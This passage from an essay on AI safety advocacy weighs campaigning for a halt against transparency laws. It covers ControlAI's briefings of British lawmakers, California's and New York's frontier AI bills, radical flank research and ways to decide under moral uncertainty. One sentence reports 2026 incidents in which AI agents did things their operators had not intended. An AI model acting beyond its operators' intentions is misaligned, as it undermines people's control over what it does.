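The parts of a plan for AI can depend on each other. The ideal arrangement might be an international body with sole authority to train frontier systems, together with courts strong enough to keep it in check. Creating the body without the courts would put one part of the ideal in place, but it could also give a few officials more power than anyone has ever had. So campaigners have to ask what each part of a good treaty would do if the rest were never adopted, rather than assume that any part of it is progress.

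### A halt or a transparency law

Some invented numbers show how these problems affect an actual decision. A group has enough money for one campaign. It could press for an international halt, which would cut existential risk by 10 percentage points, and which the campaign has a 1% chance of bringing about. Or it could press for a national transparency law, which would cut the risk by only 0.5 points. The law has a 30% chance of passing anyway and a 70% chance with the group's help, so the campaign adds 40 points. The expected cuts in risk are:

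- campaign for the halt: 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 points
- campaign for the law: 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.2 points

The law does twice as much expected good, but the halt does more if its chance is above 2%, and nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance of something that has never happened. Uncertainty about the halt's chance doesn't favour the cautious choice. A person who thinks that chance is equally likely to be 0.2% or 5% should use the average, 2.6%, and campaign for the halt.

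The two campaigns may also affect each other. Loud demands for a halt could make a transparency law look moderate. If this raised the law's chance of passing by more than 20 points, the effect would be worth more than 0.1 points, and the halt campaign would be the better choice. If lawmakers instead associated all AI regulation with the halt, and the law's chance fell by 20 points, the halt campaign would achieve nothing on balance. The law could also make a larger gain harder to reach later, as with Gaus's low peak. A halt might come about some years from now without this group's help, but voters who think the law has solved the problem might lose interest in one. If the campaign for the law lowered the chance of that later halt by more than one point, it would no longer be the better choice.

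Realists still rely on these guesses even if they refuse to multiply probability by benefit. If they prefer the law because it is achievable, they are assuming that the halt's chance is low enough, or its benefit small enough, to ignore. They can fairly reply that some guesses are better founded than others. Carey (2025) notes in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* that people often judge a proposal by whether something similar has succeeded elsewhere. California and New York already have transparency laws for AI developers, and lobbyists can count votes in a legislature. A campaign for a law also succeeds or fails within a year or two, soon enough to correct a bad estimate. But relying on precedent makes everything new look hopeless. Lawford-Smith begins her article with the end of slavery and the progress of women's equality, both of which people could once have dismissed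 for lack of precedent.

### A realpolitik approach to AI safety

In 2026 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, urged the technical AI safety field to take "a realpolitik approach". The contributor was replying to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who wanted to repair the community's norms after what he saw as the corrupting influence of power and money. The contributor agreed that the field had been politically naive but thought that trying to improve norms would repeat that mistake, because better norms would have little effect on people outside the community.

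The contributor proposed dividing the field into intellectual, political and capital arms. Researchers would keep their own norms and direct the other two arms, which would promote their ideas to legislators, executives and investors. Specialists in nuclear safety, biotechnology, epidemiology and financial crises could teach the field how to argue about risks to a whole society. Others would design regulation that makes companies bear the costs of the dangers they create. The contributor wrote that even a flawed regulator has more influence on the world than a well-mannered blog post. The aim was ambitious, since the post called a pause "obviously-needed".

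Much of this is sensible, but the post is a sketch, and it leaves out the hardest part, which is how researchers would keep authority over the people who control the money and the political contacts. Rochau, who thought that being right had blinded German liberals to their weakness, would have asked about that first. The contributor also expected insurers to help, because they put a price on hazards. Insurers can price a data breach or an industrial accident, but not human extinction, which would leave nobody to make a claim. Premiums would therefore push companies to prevent the smaller disasters but not the largest.

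### Legitimacy before morality

The LessWrong contributor wanted a realism that gets results. The English moral philosopher Bernard Williams was more interested in what separates political authority from mere force. In an essay on realism and moralism from *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, Williams (2005) objects to treating politics as applied morality. His clearest example is utilitarianism. A utilitarian surveys society from above to see what could be better, then treats politics as the means of improving it.

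Williams started from what he called the first political question: how a society can give its members order, protection, safety and enough trust to work together. It comes first because a society has to answer it before it can ask or answer any others. A state that keeps order by terrorising its people has not answered it, because the state has become part of the problem it was supposed to solve. Williams therefore held that a legitimate state must be able to justify its power to each person it claims the right to coerce, a requirement he called the basic legitimation demand. The officials of ancient Sparta made no attempt to meet this demand with their enslaved Helots. For a time, they renewed a declaration of war on the Helots whenever they took office. They ruled the Helots as enemies, so the Helots had no reason not to revolt.

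Protection and safety are both on Williams's list. A government that let companies build something likely to kill its citizens would be failing at its most basic task, so a realist can treat extinction as urgent without counting people not yet born. The same principle limits what anyone may do to prevent it. In his introduction to the book, Geoffrey Hawthorn recounts a thought experiment from one of Williams's lectures about humanitarian intervention. Williams imagined a private organisation with wise leaders, unlimited money from billionaires and enough force to stop atrocities anywhere. It would overcome every practical difficulty except the question of whom it would answer to. Any institution powerful enough to halt AI development worldwide would face the same question.

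Critics have accused Williams of quietly reintroducing morality, since the idea that everyone deserves a justification sounds like a moral principle. Hall (2015) defends him in *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand*. Williams himself answered that if this demand for justification is a moral principle, it comes with politics and does not precede it. He thought that when one group simply terrorises another, they are still in the situation that politics exists to replace.

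A utilitarian may say that legitimacy matters because people obey rules they accept, and that this is already part of feasibility. In most cases this leads to the same policy as Williams's view, but the two differ when a justification would do no good. Suppose an AI regulator could prevent a little more harm by lying to the public about its powers, and nobody would ever find out. A strict utilitarian would have no objection. Williams would say the regulator had lost some of its claim to be obeyed, because people's acceptance of a power doesn't count if that power produced it.

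### When "infeasible" means "unwelcome"

People in power have an interest in describing reforms they dislike as infeasible. Estlund quotes Rousseau's complaint that people who told him to propose what can be done might as well have told him to propose what is done already. Estlund also points out that an act can be very unlikely without being impossible. He will almost certainly never dance like a chicken while giving a lecture, for example, although he easily could. When the head of an AI company says that pausing is impossible, the reason may be that rivals would carry on, which limits what a pause would achieve. Or the company may simply not want to pause, which doesn't make pausing impossible.

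Carey answers by separating blame from prediction. He imagines activists against the death penalty who know that most voters will be unmoved by an appeal to human dignity but might respond to the cost of executions. The voters could respond to the better argument, and the activists can blame them for not doing so, but it would be irresponsible to plan the campaign as if they would. Similarly, an AI company's reluctance doesn't excuse it, but campaigners have to plan around that reluctance. Estlund could agree, since he grants that the chance of success matters when people choose practical goals. He denies only that a standard of justice is false because nobody will live up to it.

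Campaigners' predictions may also be wrong because they have absorbed the views of the powerful. Carey warns that too much pessimism can lead people to a worse outcome than they could have had, and that the steps they take towards it may close off the better one. In *Being realistic and demanding the impossible* (2019), Rossi distinguishes realists who care most about order, or about what existing institutions are for, from radical realists, who mainly investigate whether people believe in an institution because it has shaped their beliefs. Radical realists build on Williams's point about acceptance produced by power. If the public came to believe that nobody can stop AI, mainly because AI companies had spent heavily on saying so, radical realists would give that belief very little weight.

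However, the origin of a belief doesn't make it false. Companies that profit from the claim that their rivals would never stop may be right about their rivals. Their interest is a reason to look for evidence from people who gain nothing either way. Verovšek, in *Imperfect Theorizing in an Imperfect World*, doubts that this kind of criticism can correct realism's bias towards existing arrangements, because he thinks realists lack the moral foundations that social criticism requires. Rossi doesn't claim to offer a plan for the correct course of action. Radical realism can remove a bad excuse for doing nothing, but a campaigner still has to choose between the halt and the law.

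Realists have a further reason not to treat today's limits as fixed. Williams observed that a minority view can become mainstream very quickly, and that what counts as a credible option can change with it. Lawford-Smith recommends looking for changes that gradually wear away soft constraints. A judgement that a halt is infeasible therefore needs regular checking, and a failed campaign may still do some good. In the example of the halt and the law, a failed campaign for the halt would be worth 0.2 points, as much as the campaign for the law, if it raised the next one's chance of success from 1% to 3%.

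## How much to ask of governments

Some campaigners have asked for a transparency law, which they thought a legislature would pass. Others have told lawmakers that AI might kill everyone and asked for a halt, which they believed would prevent it. Their experience is fairly good evidence that politicians will listen to frank talk about extinction, but much weaker evidence about how much to ask for.

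### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI is a campaign group that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Gabriel Alfour, who co-founded Conjecture with Leahy, devised its main strategy, in which staff brief lawmakers one at a time on the risk of extinction and ask each for public support. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) recalls that policy experts had warned against this. They thought extinction and binding regulation lay outside the Overton window, the range of ideas a politician can discuss without seeming extreme. By February 2026, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers, and 112 had backed its campaign. Alfour concluded that persuasion was the easiest step, because most lawmakers had never heard of the problem.

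Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had made a similar case in June 2025 in "A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger". He argued that listeners pick up on a speaker's embarrassment, so people who mention extinction as if it were shameful to believe in it invite others to dismiss it. He thought people were more likely to be taken seriously if they treated it as a sensible worry, shared by Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies. Alfour's figures come closer to a test of this claim than Soares's evidence, which came from his own conversations.

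The total has since grown a little. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza) counted 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, with 93 at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put the figure at more than 125 at the end of July.

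Signing committed these lawmakers to very little. ControlAI gave them an alarming reason to act, then asked them to support something the governing party had already promised. Its *Campaign Statement* opens by reporting that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It adds that specialised AI is good for growth and public services, but superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It ends by asking the UK to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". It does not mention a ban, a particular bill or a vote.

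A commenter on Alfour's post counted only 35 members of the House of Commons, which has 650, among the 112. The commenter looked up what five of the 35, picked at random, had said about AI, and found that only one, Ben Lake, had spoken about superintelligence. The others had talked about deepfakes or data centres, or had said nothing. Alfour replied that he had set out to show that the experts were wrong about the Overton window, and his evidence for that narrower point is good. It doesn't show that his approach works better than others, though he writes as if it does.

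lgonza tried to supply the missing comparison by setting ControlAI beside eight other British campaigns. With about three people working on Parliament, it gained supporters at a rate of 94 a year, against 45 a year for Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill. But lgonza starts the clock in December 2024, while the staff member who gave the briefings dates the first meetings to September, in ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. That lowers the rate to 75. Among MPs alone, ControlAI was slower than the People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on leaving the European Union, which signed up 87 in a year when ControlAI needed sixteen months to get about 46. The People's Pledge had a famous cause and a sympathetic press, however, and ControlAI had neither. lgonza and a co-author belong to a group that works with ControlAI, a conflict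 of interest they declare.

The most encouraging precedent in the comparison is Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, which began in 2005 and demanded a binding national climate law when no country had one. Parliament passed one in 2008. The campaign had well over a hundred staff, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs.

### From a statement to a ban

ControlAI soon asked for more. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, tabled an amendment to let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency. In September he introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reports that ControlAI drafted it. Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked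 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and seek a treaty. At least four of them, including John McDonnell and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, are also listed as supporters of the milder statement. Agreeing to something small evidently didn't satisfy them, which should somewhat reassure anyone who fears getting stuck on one of Gaus's low peaks.

The government refused. A backbencher's bill rarely becomes law without government support. At the Labour Party conference, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the data centres and its copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought this overstated the law. Copyright owners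 can sue a developer who copies their protected work, but that is not a ban on training.

By the end of November the government sounded quite different. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham warned that AI might soon build itself without human control. He called for international agreement on four guardrails (human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and the use of AI for good) but did not propose a ban.

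It is hard to say how much of this change ControlAI caused. The group had briefed the prime minister's office, and its supporters kept the subject before Parliament. Lake led what *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) calls the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber. But events had also provided reasons for the change. In a written statement in September, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) linked the government's response to incidents that summer in which AI agents did things their operators had not intended. Burnham told a committee of MPs that his intervention came from the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, and from talks with company heads and other leaders. In the same exchange, published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he credited Rishi Sunak with founding the institute.

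This is a problem for Alfour, who counts government AI institutes among the organisations that avoided talking about extinction. Setting up a body to test AI models was an incremental step, and three years later a prime minister trusted its warning. ControlAI may well have made MPs more willing to listen to that warning, but it cannot claim that years of technical work were a distraction.

### What California and New York enacted

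California gives a closer comparison between large and small demands, because two of state senator Scott Wiener's bills about the same dangers reached the same governor. SB 1047, passed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a written safety plan, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, not by how people used them, and said it could give the public a false sense of security.

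Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and leave employees free to raise concerns about such risks. It drops the earlier bill's requirements for outside audits and a shutdown mechanism, and it does not forbid developers to release a dangerous model.

New York made a similar retreat within a single bill. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after its sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

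| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed, 2024 | Law, 2025 | Replaced before taking effect | Law, in force from 2027 |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Full shutdown mechanism | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
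| Highest fines | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

California and New York both kept the duty to disclose and dropped the ban on release. An incrementalist can point out that only the modest versions became law. But after his veto, Newsom appointed a panel of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended more transparency and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener based SB 53 on its work. Without the failed bill, there might have been no panel and no second bill. In New York, Hochul also started from a stronger bill and cut it down. Two states are too few to show whether asking for more helped the weaker laws pass.

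SB 1047 was also a compromise. It would not have stopped any company from training ever more capable models, so someone who expected superintelligence to kill everyone could hardly have thought it sufficient. Its supporters mostly cited the risk of cyberattacks and weapons, but opponents still dismissed it as a response to science fiction, so playing down extinction may not spare campaigners from ridicule.

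### The fight over federal pre-emption

Companies that dislike state laws can ask Congress to override them (pre-emption). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, although a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order.

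In 2026 two members of the House, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, proposed legislation that would have turned the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce and strengthened the federal body that tests AI models. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Leicht's *The Flood* describes how the leading safety groups rejected the proposal. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan that linked overriding state laws to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and did not mention the proposal's safety measures.

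Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, liked the draft but doubts that it would have passed in any case. He complains that a politician who cares about frontier safety, but disagrees with the safety groups on copyright or privacy, will have learned that offering a compromise is met with an advertising campaign. He also explains that the safety groups had little room to bargain because, to defeat the moratorium, they had joined a broad alliance of child safety groups, trade unions and populists of both parties. Most of these allies would never trade state laws for narrow rules on frontier AI.

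The groups were betting that a better offer would come as the public grew more worried. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the draft would cut existential risk by 0.5 percentage points, and that refusing it gives a 60% chance of a law twice as good a few years later. Refusing would then cut risk by an expected 0.6 points. If there is a one-in-five chance that the better law arrives too late to matter, the expected cut falls to 0.48 points, and the groups should have taken the deal. The people who most fear that superintelligence is close therefore have the least reason to wait for better terms. They may still have good reason to protect the states' powers, since the states have passed laws while Congress has mostly just discussed them.

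### Whether extreme demands help moderate ones

Social scientists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether it helps or harms the moderates. They ran two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement, and the researchers varied how extreme the second group's aims and methods were. When the second group used radical methods such as destroying property, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. Radical aims alone did not have this effect.

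This result is disappointing for anyone who hopes that calls for a ban will make a transparency law look mild. ControlAI and Soares have radical aims, but they pursue them through meetings, books and draft bills.

*Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), a field study by Markus Ostarek and colleagues, found a similar pattern. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil activists disrupted the M25 motorway around London for several days in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, whose overall support rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The study had no comparison group that had missed the protests, so something else could explain the rise. In the earlier example of the halt and the law, campaigning for the halt was the better choice only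 if it raised the law's chances by more than 20 points. Support for an organisation is not the same as a law's chances of passing, but a rise of 2.6 points is little evidence for an effect that large.

Radical methods can also harm the movement that uses them. *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, found across six experiments that highly disruptive or harmful protest reduced support for the movement behind it. There has already been violence in the AI debate. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and police arrested a man who had posted in an online forum run by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt. PauseAI condemned the attack. Nobody should plan a campaign around the benefits moderates might gain from such a crime. None of these studies measured how radical methods affect legislators, or tested a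 movement concerned with AI.

### Attention, parties and money

A cause can also suffer from becoming well known. Ngo (2024), in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, warned that outsiders would see AI safety advocates as seeking power, whatever their motives, because they raise money, place allies in government and try to shape what AI systems value. He expected a backlash and recommended work that was plainly legitimate, such as informing the public. A later reviewer thought this argument had become almost irrelevant. In the reviewer's opinion, any issue that becomes prominent in American politics will divide the parties unless the country changes its electoral system. Advocates would then lose one party's support as they gained the public attention they need to pass laws.

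The United States shows signs of this. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, their bill would pause advanced AI development and imprison violators for up to 20 years. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, identified the idea with one wing of one party. The libertarian magazine Reason soon objected, in *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. That objection deserves an answer from any campaigner, because a ban needs a definition that courts can apply before the dangerous system exists.

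Yet the reviewer's rule is too simple. Both parties in the Senate united in a 99 to 1 vote on a prominent question about AI. Britain also elects its MPs without proportional representation, and ControlAI's supporters there come from Labour, the Conservatives and several smaller parties. The British parties may divide once a ban has a real chance of passing, since until then an MP risks almost nothing by supporting one.

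Some campaigners think a much broader movement is needed. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2025 poll in which extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues in the article that concerns about jobs, surveillance and children's safety will bring people to protests, and that extinction can reach the agenda through an alliance with those causes. Leicht fears that such an alliance would drop extinction as soon as it had to choose between causes, and the fight over the Trahan–Obernolte draft gives his fear some support.

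Campaign spending may make the division worse. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims $140 million. Public First, which Anthropic has funded, spends on the other side. Their best-known contest was the 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, lost to Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start. Leicht puts the sum spent in support of Bores at $19 million.

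One primary with a strong favourite is weak evidence of whether money can win elections. Leicht thinks the race did more damage through its effect on the politicians watching. Congressional leaders began advising members to take no position on AI, because taking one might draw millions of dollars in spending against them. He also argues that a few closely connected groups make an easy target, and that opponents can cancel out their spending with much smaller sums. Staff at the frontier companies are about to become rich as those companies sell shares to the public, and he wants donors to fund many separate groups, including Republican, pro-technology and left-wing ones that disagree with each other. His advice is plausible, though donors who care about extinction would be funding some groups whose policies they think are useless.

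### Modest demands and hidden reasons

Making a small request is different from concealing the motive for it, though people arguing about strategy often conflate the two. A campaigner can tell a minister that AI may cause human extinction and that only a worldwide halt would be enough, then ask for a law on incident reporting because it could pass this year. The minister knows what the campaigner thinks and can judge the request accordingly. Another campaigner with the same beliefs might ask for the same law but talk only about consumer protection. Most of the evidence for incrementalism supports the first approach as much as the second.

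ControlAI has faced this accusation itself, over a campaign against deepfakes (fake images or recordings made with AI) that it ran before its campaign on superintelligence. A commenter on Alfour's post suspected that it had exaggerated the harm of deepfakes in order to slow AI down for other reasons. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. Whoever is right, the suspicion shows how concealment can damage trust, because once people know that a group's main concern is extinction, they start to doubt what it told them about everything else.

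The earlier figures, a risk reduction of 0.5 points for a transparency law and 10 for a halt, suggest how much harm this could do. Suppose hiding the motive makes the law 10 percentage points more likely to pass, which lowers expected risk by 0.05 points. Suppose also that the truth has an even chance of coming out, and that lawmakers who feel deceived become less willing to support a halt later. If exposure lowers the halt's chance by more than one percentage point, hiding the motive does more harm than good. People who expect to ask for much more in a few years therefore have especially strong reason to protect their credibility.

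Concealment also makes for worse laws. A legislator who believes a bill is about fraud has no reason to defend a clause on models that a company uses only internally, and may trade it away for something that matters to fraud victims. If the clause survives, officials who do not know its purpose are unlikely to enforce it well. Williams's objection to a regulator that lies about its powers would apply here too.

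Alfour holds advocates to a stricter standard than this. He thinks anyone who works on AI policy and believes in extinction risk is dishonest if they don't make that belief abundantly clear, and he criticises the AI Security Institute for publishing a report on AI trends that does not mention extinction. This seems too strict. Lobbyists with several honest reasons for a law may lead with the one their listener cares about, as long as they do not deny the others or let the listener form a false idea of what they want. A government institute also has to keep its official findings separate from what its staff privately fear. The institute was still frank in the letter that Burnham read to MPs, where it said that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and that it remained "highly uncertain" about this.

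## Deciding when moral theories disagree

People who worry about AI are rarely certain of one moral theory. Someone may usually find total utilitarianism convincing, yet suspect that people who will never exist have no claim on anyone, or that some acts are wrong however much good they do. Better evidence about AI would not settle these doubts, because they concern which moral theory is right rather than what the facts are. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. A society has a related problem when its citizens are each confident in their moral views but disagree with one another. As *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* observes, philosophers study the two problems in separate fields, although both arise because intelligent people who reason in good faith disagree about moral questions.

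### Four methods for one person

The simplest method is to act on the theory one finds most likely, but this ignores how much is at stake under each theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe someone who is 60% confident that eating meat is fine and 40% confident that it is as bad as cannibalism, and who only slightly prefers the taste of meat. The more likely theory permits eating meat, but it seems wiser to eat something else.

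MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend a method that takes the stakes into account, which is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is right. For each option, one multiplies its choiceworthiness on each theory by one's credence in that theory, meaning one's degree of confidence in it, and adds up the results:

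expected choiceworthiness of A = p₁ × CW₁(A) + p₂ × CW₂(A) + …

This is the expected value calculation from earlier, with moral theories in place of possible outcomes.

The moral parliament relies on imagined bargaining more than calculation. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, proposed it as "a kind of metaphor" and did not think it was exactly correct. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, worked it out in more detail. A person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates trade votes and propose compromises before voting. They believe a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to bargain with a small minority. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

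Greaves and Cotton-Barratt instead use bargaining theory, specifically a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. They treat moral theories as if they were people negotiating a deal. The "disagreement point" is what happens if the negotiators fail to agree. For each option, one calculates how much better it is than the disagreement point according to each theory, raises each gain to the power of one's credence in that theory, and multiplies the results. One then chooses the option with the highest product.

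### A theory held at 1%

Suppose an engineer could hand control of society to an AI system that might fill the galaxy with happy digital minds. She gives 1% credence to a theory on which this gamble is worth +1,000,000, and 99% to theories on which it is worth −100 because humans would lose control of their future. Refusing is worth 0 either way. A third option is a compromise in which humans stay in charge but promise digital minds a share of the resources of space. This is worth +300,000 on the unlikely theory and −0.5 on the rest. The numbers are invented and already account for her doubts about the facts.

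| Method | Choice between gambling and refusing | Choice with the compromise added |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest theory | Refuse | Refuse |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Gamble | Gamble |
| Moral parliament | Refuse | Compromise |
| Bargaining | A lottery with a 1% chance of the gamble | Compromise |

Whether following the likeliest theory gives the obvious answer depends on how the engineer counts her theories. If the 99% is split evenly among two hundred slightly different theories, each has a credence of just under 0.5%. The 1% theory is then the likeliest, and she should gamble despite being 99% sure that it is wrong. Newberry and Ord raise this objection with an example in which egoism, with a credence of 10%, beats ten versions of utilitarianism with 9% each.

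Expected choiceworthiness does not depend on how she divides up the theories. It is 0.01 × 1,000,000 − 0.99 × 100 = +9,901 for the gamble and about +3,000 for the compromise, so she gambles even when the compromise is available.

In a parliament of a hundred, 99 delegates oppose the gamble and one supports it. The delegates think the lone supporter's vote gives the gamble a 1% chance of being chosen, which means an expected loss of 1 point for the majority and an expected gain of 10,000 for the lone delegate. Under the compromise, the majority loses only half a point and the lone delegate gains 300,000, so all hundred prefer it. The majority would refuse a compromise that made them lose 2 points. Multiplying every figure on the unlikely theory by a million would not change the outcome, because its delegate would still have one vote and prefer the compromise to a 1% chance of the gamble.

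Bargaining leads to much the same result. Suppose the disagreement point is the worst option on each theory, which is refusing on the unlikely theory and gambling on the others. If the engineer uses a lottery that selects the gamble with probability q, the product to maximise is (1,000,000q)⁰·⁰¹ × (100(1 − q))⁰·⁹⁹, which is highest when q is 0.01. She should therefore take the gamble and hand over society with a probability of 1%. A lottery is a strange way to decide the future of humanity, but there is nothing to trade when there are only two options. When the compromise is also available, it has the highest product, so she should choose it without a lottery.

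### Fanaticism

Under expected choiceworthiness, the engineer's decision can depend on a theory she almost certainly rejects. This is called fanaticism, which means letting a very improbable theory or outcome settle a choice because so much would be at stake if it were true. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) defines a fanatic more strictly, as someone who prefers a tiny enough chance of a large enough prize to a modest good for certain. The engineer's one per cent credence isn't tiny, but she would keep choosing the gamble until her credence fell to about one in ten thousand. If the gamble were worth a billion on the unlikely theory, she would keep choosing it until her credence fell to about one in ten million.

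Moral uncertainty can fail to moderate utilitarianism when enough future lives are at stake. Bostrom's smaller estimate of the number of future lives was 10¹⁶. A person who accepts that estimate, counts lives on a common scale and gives total utilitarianism only 1% credence still has to give the future the weight of 10¹⁴ lives, thousands of times the number of people now alive. In almost any choice that affects the odds of human survival, she would act as if she were certain of total utilitarianism.

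MacAskill and colleagues discuss a harder case. Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that does someone slight harm. He has 99% confidence in utilitarianism, on which the lie is worth +9.99, and 1% in a view on which lying is absolutely wrong. If "absolutely wrong" means minus infinity, the method requires Doug to let ten people die. But he should also give some credence to a view on which letting them die is infinitely wrong. Both options then come out infinitely bad, and the method cannot rank them.

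Their main reply is that uncertainty about facts raises the same difficulty, since nobody can entirely rule out an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers. They expect any solution to that problem to work for moral theories too. This is a reasonable defence of treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike, but since they admit that nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution, it doesn't help the engineer.

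Methods that avoid fanaticism have faults too. Suppose the engineer can swap her gamble for one that is very slightly less likely to succeed but worth a thousand times as much, and can repeat this as often as she likes. Each swap looks sensible, but enough of them leave her with almost no chance of gaining anything. If she is not fanatical, she must either refuse a swap that looks sensible or accept every swap while still preferring her original gamble to the final one. Newberry and Ord cite a proof by the philosopher Nick Beckstead that every non-fanatical method has one of these faults.

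### Whether theories share a scale

Calculating the figure of +9,901 requires treating a point on one theory as worth the same as a point on another. A gambler can add up outcomes because they are all in dollars, but moral theories have no obvious common unit. Kaczmarek and colleagues contrast a strict theory of duty, which only permits or forbids acts, with a form of utilitarianism that only ranks outcomes as better or worse. It is hard to say how many points of welfare equal one forbidden act.

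The choice of scale can determine whether the engineer should take the gamble. If she divides every figure on the unlikely theory by a thousand, the theory still ranks her options in the same order and by the same proportions. But the gamble is now worth +1,000 on that theory, so its expected choiceworthiness is 10 − 99 = −89 and she should refuse it, even though nothing about the world or her moral beliefs has changed. The bargaining solution stays the same under any such rescaling, which is one of its main attractions.

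MacAskill and his co-authors think many theories can be compared directly. Where they can't, they propose adjusting the scales so that the options' values are equally spread out on each theory. When the engineer must gamble or refuse, the gamble then counts as +1 on the unlikely theory and −1 on the rest. Its expected choiceworthiness is −0.98, so the engineer refuses.

This adjustment has a flaw of its own, because adding an option that nobody wants can change the result. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Abdullah has to choose among grant applications and is unsure whether animals count morally. His figures are:

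| Application | If all species count | If only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that affects humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose he finds the two theories equally likely and adjusts the scales so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same on each. Without the migraine application, he should fund eradicating the disease. With it, the figures in the first column range from −50 to 20 instead of from 10 to 20, so the differences among the other three options in that column shrink to a seventh of their former size. He should then choose the cash, so the migraine application changes his decision even though he would never fund it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest fixing this by setting the scales using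 only options that no other option beats on every theory.

### Problems with making deals

Bargaining can also lead to fanaticism, because the result depends on the disagreement point. Suppose that failing to agree would be worth 0 on the engineer's unlikely theory but less than −10,000 on all the others. The likelier theories would then have such a weak bargaining position that, if no compromise were available, the bargaining solution would be to take the gamble. Real negotiators can find out what will happen if talks fail, but there is no such fact to find out when moral theories disagree, so the engineer has to choose the disagreement point herself.

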